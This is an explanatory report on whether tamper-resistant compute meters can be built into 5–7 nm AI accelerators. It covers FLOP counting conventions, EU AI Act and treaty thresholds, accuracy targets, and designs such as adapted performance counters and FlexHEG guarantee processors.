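# On-chip compute metering for AI governance: can it be built at 5–7 nm?

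## What an on-chip compute meter is and why it has been proposed

An on-chip compute meter is circuitry inside an AI accelerator that counts the arithmetic operations the chip performs and reports the total in a form the chip's owner cannot falsify. A household electricity meter sits in the customer's building and is sealed because the customer has a reason to want a low reading. Researchers in AI governance have proposed compute meters for a similar reason. Several laws now impose duties based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and regulators learn that amount from the company that trained it.

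### Accelerators, tensor cores and FLOP

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The usual example is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), and Nvidia dominates the market for these chips. Training a neural network means repeatedly multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers) and slightly adjusting some of the numbers each time. A GPU does most of this work in its tensor cores, each of which multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a running sum.

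The unit of measure is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a version of scientific notation. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m × n × k multiplications and about as many additions, so engineers count it as 2mnk FLOP, or 128 FLOP for two 4 × 4 matrices. The training runs that legislators worry about exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

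FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the rate at which they are performed. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That peak is theoretical, and *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* stresses that real workloads fall far below it. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. In the same time, they would do 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 per cent and 1.25 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. So an inspector who knew exactly how many chips a company had and how long it ran them could still be unsure whether the run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. A meter would let the inspector measure utilisation instead of guessing it.

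### Why laws count compute

Compute is attractive to regulate as a proxy for what a model can do, because more of it has so far tended to produce more capable models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of a workshop of hardware-security and policy researchers, puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at more than fourfold a year over a decade.

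Compute is also more practical to regulate than inputs such as data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarising a 19-author report, gives four reasons: large-scale compute is detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Regulators would also need to cover only a small share of chips. By the report's estimate, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of chips at 7 nm or below in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

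The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law to use the measure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such a model may be classed as posing systemic risk, in which case its provider must evaluate it, secure it and track serious incidents. A lower threshold, 10²³, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act's definition of a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The words "or assignment" would puzzle an engineer, since an assignment can move a number without calculating anything, and what a meter should count is a separate question.

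In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order also covered providers that hosted clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running continuously at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

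The proxy has known weaknesses. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the threshold will have to change as algorithms and hardware improve. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, lists ways for a developer to get a strong model without crossing the threshold in a single training run. The developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger one, enlarge a model after its first training, or use the extra computation when the model answers questions. A meter would only partly address these weaknesses, because it would count all of those operations but somebody would still have to decide which of them belonged to which model.

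### The figures are self-reported

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of being able to reasonably foresee that it will. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI), the notice must give the company's estimate of the compute and explain how the company made it, including any approximations. *Training compute thresholds*, a study in a collection of external research on the AI Act, describes two estimation methods. The hardware-based method, used in the example above, starts from the chips and the hours they ran, while the parameter-based method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both methods depend on information that the developer holds.

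Ansari surveyed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking a reported figure or detecting a run that a company never declared. This may be tolerable for domestic law, because a company that lies to the Commission risks penalties, and its employees and cloud providers also know something about its runs. The gap is a much bigger problem between rival states, and demand for meters is strongest in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which include some form of on-chip verification.

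The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues for secure hardware because purely mathematical proofs of what a computer did still require far too much computation to be practical for AI workloads, and monitoring without a secure hardware base is easy to undermine. This argument applies to secure hardware in general. A counter next to the tensor cores has the further advantage of registering the operations themselves, which would otherwise have to be inferred from a power sensor or a billing record.

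### The five functions of a meter

A working meter has to count, accumulate, store, sign and report. Parts for all five jobs exist somewhere in commercial electronics.

**Counting** means recording each batch of arithmetic as the chip executes it. GPUs already have performance counters, registers that tally events such as floating-point operations and memory accesses to help programmers find out why their code is slow. These counters are poorly suited to governance because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user can control and reset them. A secure meter is a counter whose value the owner cannot set or reset. Much of chip security protects the user from outsiders, but here the user is the possible attacker.

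**Accumulating** means adding the counts from hundreds of tensor cores into one total for as long as the chip runs. A 64-bit register that counts every FLOP would overflow after about five hours on a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a designer needs to use a wider register or count in larger units.

**Storing** means keeping the total when the chip loses power. Otherwise, an owner could erase the record of a month of training by restarting the chip. This requires a monotonic counter, a stored value that can only increase, and the counter needs non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.

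**Signing** ties a reading to a particular chip. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and the verifier holds the matching public key. The chip uses its private key to compute a digital signature for the reading. Anyone with the public key can then check that this chip produced the reading and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature does not guarantee that the reading is accurate, because someone could corrupt the count before it reaches the signing circuit. O'Gara and colleagues also note this limit for secure cryptographic modules generally.

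**Reporting** gets the signed reading to a regulator or treaty inspector. It also has to prevent replay, in which the owner submits last month's reading as today's. The standard remedy is for the verifier to send a fresh random number that the chip must include in the data it signs. Some AI developers want to keep their clusters off the internet, so the report may have to be delivered without a live connection. A frontier training run may also use a hundred thousand chips, each with its own report.

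An attacker can defeat the meter by exploiting a weakness in any one of its functions, so a chip that already has good signing hardware, as the H100 does, is still some way from having a meter.

### Location checks, licences and off-switches

Policy papers often discuss metering together with several other hardware-enabled mechanisms, though each serves a different purpose. These mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that help to verify or enforce a rule on the chip's use.

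Location verification establishes where a chip is and does not measure how much arithmetic it performs. Usually, servers at known locations send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, also concerns location, though supporters of metering sometimes cite it as if it covered metering.

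Offline licensing ties a chip's performance to a cryptographic licence for a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into the licence, a meter, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when that amount is used up. The meter can work without the other two parts. Remote shutdown goes further because it lets an outside authority disable the chip, for instance by withholding a renewal.

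The difference between metering and remote disablement is political as well as technical. Ansari classes metering as monitoring and off-switches as enforcement, and argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that kind of leverage. A government might accept a sealed counter but reject a foreign off-switch. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat the categories separately. Of their eight proposals, four include kill-switches, three include firmware-based licensing and seven include a registry of chip locations.

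Some designs can both verify claims and enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor that watches an accelerator's activity from inside a tamper-protected enclosure and can do both. A bare meter does much less, and cannot distinguish training a model from running a finished one, since both consist largely of matrix multiplication.

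### Process nodes, and which chips use them

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Decades ago, names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" corresponded to a dimension of the transistor in nanometres, but today they are commercial labels. A smaller number still indicates a newer process that fits more transistors into each square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm, has about 54 billion transistors, while the H100, made at 5 nm, has 80 billion in nearly the same area. Manufacturers also sell refined versions of a process under their own names. The H100's process, for example, is called "4N" but belongs to the 5 nm family.

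| Accelerator | Manufacturer and process | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC N7 | 7 nm |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | SMIC; some dies from TSMC | 7 nm |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 4N | 5 nm |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | TSMC 4NP | 5 nm |
| Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC 3 nm | 3 nm |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | TSMC 3 nm | 3 nm |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm | 3 nm |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, and SMIC is its largest Chinese counterpart. As the table shows, 5–7 nm is no longer the leading edge. Nvidia's and Microsoft's new accelerators for 2026 are 3 nm parts, and AMD has announced 2 nm compute dies for its MI400 series. The 5–7 nm generations still matter because data centres already own A100, H100 and Blackwell chips made on them, and Chinese chipmakers depend on these processes. The node makes little difference to how a meter counts, since counting takes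 ordinary logic circuits, but it makes more difference to storage, because the flash memory in a typical microcontroller does not carry over to these processes.

### No published prototype

Ansari's April 2026 review rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The rating is based on published literature, not tests on silicon, so it could leave out work that a chip company has not published.

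Later publications have not changed the situation. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a student research project, estimated training compute from power and memory readings on a small hobbyist board, with an average error of 4.5 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the software ran on a board that the experimenter controlled, and the project did not test workloads designed to fool the estimator. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026) measures the energy that known matrix multiplications consume, and deliberately uses no hardware operation counter. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* calls for public computing centres to start publishing GPU readings now, but concedes that operators control those readings and that trustworthy measurement channels "will probably require years of R&D".

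The Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security built a governance demonstration on secure hardware. The demonstration protected a model leased to an untrusted customer but did not meter compute. As of early October 2026, nobody has published a working meter that performs all five functions on an AI accelerator and withstands an owner's attempts to cheat it.

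## Specifying what to count and how accurately

An engineer building the missing meter would first need to know exactly what to count, and "count the FLOP" is too vague. The choice of counting convention can raise the reading for a single training run by a third or double it, even if the counter works perfectly. Laws and treaty proposals do not specify many of these conventions.

### The theoretical count: 6ND

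The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The formula assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token.

The factor of six comes from adding the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and predicts the next one. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP per token. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more here, one to calculate the adjustment and one to carry the error back to the previous layer, so this pass takes 4N FLOP per token. *Training compute thresholds* applies the formula to Meta's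 Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, and gets 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 6ND formula omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. A calculation that includes it gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ for the same model, so 6ND is only about 6 per cent too low. The gap is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. Attention adds a fraction roughly equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). Llama's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4 per cent at 8,000 tokens but about two-thirds at 131,000, the length Meta used for about 5 per cent of the training.

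The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept the formula for large dense models, but their test of "large" seems to contain a slip. It compares the passage length with the number of parameters, and any modern language model passes that easily. The scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the footnote cites, compares the passage length with the model's width.

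Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, N should include only the parameters used per token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, N is 40 billion.

### What the chips execute: up to 8ND

6ND counts model FLOP, the operations training needs in theory, whereas a meter next to the tensor cores would count hardware FLOP, the operations the chips execute.

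A common memory-saving technique can push the two far apart. The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations, and a large model produces more of them than the chips can comfortably store. Developers often discard the activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them means running the forward pass a second time:

2ND + 2ND + 4ND = 8ND

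Recomputing every layer raises even an error-free operation count by a third, from 6ND to 8ND, for the same model. Developers can also recompute only some layers, so any total in that range is normal, and it is impossible to tell from the total alone how much of it was recomputation.

Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), providers may leave recomputed activations out of their compute count. A perfect meter would therefore read 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a fully recomputed run that counts as 10²⁵ FLOP under the AI Act, and a run that reached 10²⁵ FLOP on the meter might count as only 7.5 × 10²⁴.

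A rule could limit either hardware FLOP or model FLOP. A limit on hardware FLOP penalises developers whose chips have little memory, because they have to recompute more to train the same model. A limit on model FLOP avoids this, but someone must subtract the recomputed work. Checking the subtraction requires details of the model and its training code that developers may treat as trade secrets.

The same ambiguity affects the Commission's other accepted method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak FLOP/s and their average utilisation. "Utilisation" can mean the fraction of peak FLOP/s that the chips executed, including recomputation, or only the fraction that went into model FLOP. *Training compute thresholds* uses the second meaning, model FLOP utilisation. Engineers calculate this from the tokens processed per second and an assumed number of FLOP per token,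 usually 6N. With that assumption, multiplying utilisation by chips, seconds and peak rate returns 6ND.

This weakens the study's proposal that regulators compare a provider's hardware-based estimate with its parameter-based one and treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance. If the provider calculated utilisation from tokens, the two figures will agree even if it falsified the token count. A meter reading would be an independent second figure, provided both sides knew which kind of FLOP it counted.

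### Number formats and sparsity

Tensor cores can work in several number formats. Halving the bits per number reduces precision but typically doubles the speed. The H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1,979 in 8-bit. Blackwell chips also have a 4-bit mode.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The US export control classification for advanced AI chips that Ansari discusses, 3A090, instead uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of the operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 for both 16-bit operations (989 × 16) and 8-bit operations (1,979 × 8).

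Bit-weighting makes sense for comparing chips, since a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score by quoting a different format. It makes less sense for a limit on training, because a developer who moved a run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve the weighted total while performing the same number of operations. According to *Training compute thresholds*, models trained with equal FLOP at different precisions differ only marginally in capability. Counting operations equally regardless of precision therefore looks right for training thresholds, at least for the formats the paper names, which go down to 8 bits.

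It is harder to decide how to count operations in extreme formats. The study also considers BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with additions of one-bit values, and suggests that the 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16. This figure comes from comparing energy use on a 7 nm chip, where a 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 7.66 picojoules and the BitNet equivalent uses 0.20. Weighting operations by energy contradicts the study's own advice to count them equally, and a regulator who did so would no longer be metering FLOP.

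Structured sparsity introduces another factor of two. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and the tensor core skips them. The hardware finishes a matrix multiplication in half the time, and Nvidia's data sheets describe this as a doubled peak rate, as if the chip had performed the skipped operations too. The study recommends counting only operations on non-zero parameters. These figures are for one H100 running for an hour at its peak:

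| Arithmetic | Operations executed | Data-sheet count | Executed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16-bit, 2:4 sparse | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit, dense | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit, 2:4 sparse | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |

The simplest solution is for the meter to keep a separate total for each format and count sparse operations as executed. Regulators can then apply whatever weights they agree on, and change them later without changing the chip. Separate totals would also help when a chip runs 16-bit training and 8-bit inference side by side. The study's only suggestion for that case is to assume the smaller format throughout, which overstates the total.

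### Integers and non-matrix arithmetic

The AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, while the revoked US executive order also covered integer operations. Tensor cores on the A100 and H100 can multiply 8-bit integers, so if a meter ignored integer operations, anyone who found a way to train with integer arithmetic could avoid being counted. Keeping a separate total for integer operations would prevent this with little overhead.

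Neither of the Commission's estimation methods counts the "assignments" in the Act's definition of a floating-point operation, so a specification can reasonably count only additions and multiplications.

Some of that arithmetic, such as normalisation and vector addition, happens outside the tensor cores. *Training compute thresholds* considers it a small enough share of training to ignore. That holds for ordinary workloads, but a developer trying to avoid the meter could run matrix multiplications on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. On an H100, these reach about 134 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, less than a seventh of the tensor cores' rate. This would be slow, but it would add up across a large fleet. A rough count of non-tensor arithmetic would be enough to expose the evasion.

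### Failed, repeated and auxiliary work

When chips fail during a long training run, the developer returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost steps, so a meter counts those steps twice. This usually adds little to the count. *Training compute thresholds* reports that failures about every three hours reduced the Llama 3 run's utilisation by roughly 1 per cent. The Commission's list of exclusions does not mention repeated steps.

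Work that never reaches the final model can account for much more compute. The European Commission lets providers leave out exploratory research, failed experiments whose results they discard, evaluations, and the training of auxiliary models such as the reward models that grade a model's answers. A provider that generates 100 samples of synthetic data (training material that another model writes) and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible, in which case it need not count any. The external study had recommended excluding all generation of reusable synthetic data, though it acknowledged that recital 111 of the Act names synthetic data as part of training.

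A chip executes the same kinds of matrix multiplication in all these cases, so no counting circuit could apply the Commission's rules. The total from every chip a developer used is best understood as an upper limit on the work those chips contributed to a model, and the developer may try to justify deductions from it. The total may be less than all the work behind the model if some of that work was done on chips used by others, for instance because the developer started from an existing model.

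### Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s

At 40 per cent of its 16-bit dense peak, an H100 performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Reaching the EU threshold therefore takes

10²⁵ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

which gives the 29 days for 10,000 chips quoted earlier.

If the 40 per cent is model FLOP utilisation and the developer recomputes every activation, the chips are executing at 53 per cent of their peak. A hardware meter then passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 22, a week before the run crosses the legal threshold. If the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40 per cent utilisation, the run crosses the threshold on day 15. An inspector who mistakenly used the data sheet's sparse peak for the original run would calculate that it had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by day 29.

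### The European margin of 30 per cent

The reported figure has had legal consequences for some time, and they recently became heavier. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

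The accuracy requirement is loose by comparison. The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. Providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, particularly before training has finished.

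A 30 per cent margin leaves a wide range of uncertainty near the threshold. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 10²⁵, and so could one that reports 1.43 × 10²⁵. Full recomputation makes a hardware reading 33 per cent higher than the model FLOP, so an honest report could differ from a perfect meter's reading by more than the margin.

Even a 30 per cent margin of error can be hard to achieve without measuring utilisation. In one of the annex's worked examples, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and estimates that a model that took 370,000 H100-hours used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate is within that margin only if the true utilisation was between 35 and 65 per cent, but *Training compute thresholds* gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent. The study also cites a comparison of 23 pairs of hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, which differed by a factor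 of 1.4 on average.

The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. This is a good reason for a meter to store raw totals and leave the comparison with a threshold to software outside the chip.

### What a treaty verifier would need

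A treaty verifier could not rely on a provider's "best judgement", because the other party might be a government that wants to conceal a training run and would treat any permitted error as extra allowance. Deductions for recomputation or failed experiments would also require detailed access to each party's AI programme, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that there may be no organisation that every party would trust with such access. Hardware FLOP is therefore the more practical treaty quantity, though it is further from what the EU regulates.

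How accurate the meter must be depends on what the verifier wants to know. A 30 per cent error is tolerable for checking whether a declared run stayed under a limit. Compute in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, or 30 per cent in roughly ten weeks, so a country that used the whole margin would gain a lead of about ten weeks.

Finding an undeclared run is much harder. A fleet of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A 30 per cent error on that total is 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to hide more than thirty runs at the EU threshold. Even a 1 per cent error is slightly more than one such run. More frequent readings would help detect a run concentrated in a single month, but would help less with one that used a small share of every chip all year. The verifier also needs a declaration of the legitimate work that is as accurate as the meter, and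 this may be harder to achieve than accurate metering.

The specification should set its accuracy limit on systematic error, because random errors mostly cancel across many meters. If each of 10,000 meters had an independent random error of 5 per cent, the total would be off by about 0.05 per cent. If a design flaw made every meter read 5 per cent low, the total would also be 5 per cent low. A target of 1 per cent for systematic under-reading is a reasonable starting point, though no law or treaty sets that figure and a verifier monitoring a larger fleet would want a smaller one.

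The reporting interval should depend on how fast modern clusters run. The fleet of 100,000 H100s could reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about three days, well within the two-week notice period. Daily readings would limit unreported work to about a third of that threshold.

Meters will also break. *Training compute thresholds* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a hardware failure about every half hour, and most failures will have nothing to do with cheating. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives as a design goal, and they consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use. Only guarantees about future use need a mechanism that permanently disables the chip. A meter that only verifies past use can therefore let a chip keep working after a fault, as long as the fault leaves a permanent mark and the meter keeps its earlier total.

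Missing readings still need a penalty, or owners would have a reason to break their meters. The verifier could count each gap as if the chip had run at its fastest rate throughout. If 50 chips in 100,000 lost a day's reading, this would add well under 1 per cent to the fleet's total, so honest operators would lose little.

The two uses lead to quite different specifications. The figures in the treaty column are engineering targets derived from the calculations above, and the range there assumes a Blackwell chip running at its 4-bit peak for five years.

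| Requirement | EU reporting | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Training FLOP less permitted exclusions; all precisions equal | All executed operations, with a multiply-add counted as two; separate totals by format, including integers |
| Range | Thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP per model | At least 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations per chip |
| Error | Within 30% of the reported estimate | No more than 1% systematic under-reading |
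| Reporting interval | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing 10²⁵ | Daily |
| Behaviour on failure | No meter required; provider documents its uncertainties | Keep the last total, record the fault permanently, charge the gap at peak rate |

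## Choosing between the three proposed designs

Researchers have proposed three kinds of hardware that might meet such a specification. The cheapest adapts the performance counters that GPUs already contain. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, seals an accelerator in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. Embedded security blocks are thousands of small locking circuits spread across the chip. Ansari compares all three as architectures for on-chip metering, but only the adapted counters measure arithmetic directly. FlexHEG mostly makes measurements trustworthy, and the security blocks limit how much the chip may compute.

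### Adapted performance counters

A 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposes adapting the counters. According to Ansari's summary of the report, the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, and PCIe, which connects a GPU to its host computer. Kulp and colleagues suggest adding logic that gives these counters a maximum value set by a licence.

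A regulator could sign a licence allowing one particular chip built this way to perform, say, 10²⁰ FLOP. The chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs its internal controllers, would check the signature and store the limit. It would then read the counters at short intervals and add each increase to a running total. When the total reached the limit, the chip would slow down until the owner supplied another licence. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 10²⁰ FLOP in just under three days. This scheme is the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe, with the performance counters as the meter. In RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

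Ansari calls this the lowest-cost path because it builds on existing silicon, and the manufacturer might be able to deliver it as a firmware update. It would rely on two protections that Petrie and Aarne explain. Secure boot stops a chip from running firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and rollback protection stops it from running versions numbered below a minimum stored in secure memory. Without rollback protection, an owner could remove the meter by reinstalling older firmware. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a chip's next licence could depend on auditors having received evidence of how the owner used the last one.

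The design assumes that the counters measure the right quantity, and the claim that the H100 already counts FLOP needs qualification. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists the metrics that one of Nvidia's monitoring interfaces has offered since the H100's generation. These include utilisation, the mix of instruction types, tensor-core activity, and PCIe and NVLink traffic, but no running total of FLOP. Monitoring software would have to estimate the total from tensor-core activity and the chip's peak rate, and the accuracy of such estimates is a separate problem. The interface's tensor categories are integer, double precision, half precision and "any". It has no category for 8-bit floating point, so it could not supply the separate totals by format that a treaty meter should keep. The chip's circuits may record more than this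 interface reports.

The other assumption is that everyone trusts the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors would find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor. A European regulator might accept Nvidia's word that the firmware counts compute correctly. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have to accept the word of the other's chipmakers.

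Ansari judges adapted counters the weakest of the three designs against a determined adversary, because firmware interfaces expose them. A chipmaker could remove much of this exposure by giving the meter its own registers, with no reset command and no connection to the owner's software. But this requires new silicon, so the design would lose much of its cost advantage.

### FlexHEG: a supervised accelerator in a sealed enclosure

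Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple developed FlexHEG in a series of papers from 2024 onwards. The *flex HEGs memo* sketched the idea in July 2024, and *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller design a month later. The accelerator and its memory share one enclosure with a second processor, which later papers call a guarantee processor. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world, so every instruction and piece of data has to pass through it.

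When the owner submits a program, the guarantee processor inspects it and releases it to the accelerator if the current rules allow. Petrie and colleagues call this gate an interlock. While the program runs, the guarantee processor gathers what evidence it can: instructions, inputs and outputs, snapshots of memory, and usage metrics from the accelerator. It records how much computation went into each result and sends that record with the result, which is how the design would add up work across many chips. If the rules cap the size of a training run, the guarantee processor can refuse to release an operation that would exceed the cap.

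If sensors in the enclosure detect drilling, probing or a similar attack, the system erases its secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The rules are software and can be updated, which is useful because nobody has settled what to count. The guarantee processor accepts a new version of the rules only if enough of an agreed group of parties have signed it.

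It is less clear how the guarantee processor would get its FLOP count. If an instruction tells the accelerator to multiply an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix, the guarantee processor can count 2mnk FLOP. But GPUs run general programs, and even a short program can contain a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the data, so the guarantee processor can't always calculate the FLOP count from the instructions before the program runs.

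The guarantee processor could instead get usage data from the accelerator, and the memo lists performance counters among the processor's possible inputs. Petrie and colleagues think the guarantee processor could likely observe instructions and communications without relying on the accelerator, but they consider it unclear how far it could rely on the accelerator's usage metrics. At a minimum, it could use its own clock, although multiplying running time by peak speed gives only an upper limit on the computation performed. For an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, that limit is two and a half times the true figure. A FlexHEG device that needs an accurate reading will therefore probably also need good counters inside the accelerator.

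Petrie and colleagues prefer to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip. Outsiders can audit a separate chip more easily than part of a proprietary accelerator, and it could work with accelerators from several manufacturers. But someone could divert accelerators from the supply chain before the guarantee processor is installed. Pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that neither works alone, would reduce this risk.

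Petrie and Aarne compare building the guarantee processor into the accelerator die with retrofitting it. Putting it on the die makes its signals harder to intercept and removes the opportunity to divert an unguarded chip, but it requires the manufacturer's help and years of preparation. A retrofit could be quicker. The processor might replace the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the cluster, or plug into a spare PCIe slot and read the accelerator's memory. A retrofitted processor can monitor data moving in and out of the accelerator, and perhaps what is in memory, but it has to infer or spot-check the arithmetic in between.

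FlexHEG also depends on whether someone can build the enclosure. IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell tamper-responding enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but an H100 gives off about 700 watts, far more heat than these enclosures were designed to handle. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000. They did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements.

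### The unmeasured cost of inspecting all traffic

An H100's NVLink connections can carry 900 gigabytes per second. A 32-bit security microcontroller running at 100 MHz can move at most 0.4 gigabytes per second, so it would be more than 2,000 times too slow to copy that traffic itself. FlexHEG would therefore need fast dedicated circuits on the data path, with the guarantee processor controlling them.

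The only published number for the cost is an estimate by Petrie and colleagues that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power. They assume 60 operations to encrypt each byte with AES-256, a standard encryption method:

900 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 60 = 5.4 × 10¹³ operations/s

5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 per cent

The estimate divides by the H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic. According to the report's footnote, the figure of 60 comes from Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude. It is the right order of magnitude, since AES-256 puts each byte through 14 rounds of a few operations each. The comparison with the H100's peak rate is weaker, because the chip reaches that rate only when its tensor cores multiply matrices, and tensor cores are no use for the table look-ups and bitwise operations that make up AES. A real design would add encryption circuits, as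 Nvidia already does for the H100's PCIe traffic, and these would take up chip area and use power. The estimate also leaves out authentication, which lets a receiver detect altered data.

Inspecting traffic adds delay beyond the overhead of encryption. Petrie and colleagues list the size of that delay among their open research questions, and Ansari found in 2026 that published work still did not cover the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. The effect would depend on the workload. At 900 gigabytes per second, an extra microsecond would double the time for a 900-kilobyte transfer, from one microsecond to two, but would barely affect a one-gigabyte transfer, which takes about 1.1 milliseconds.

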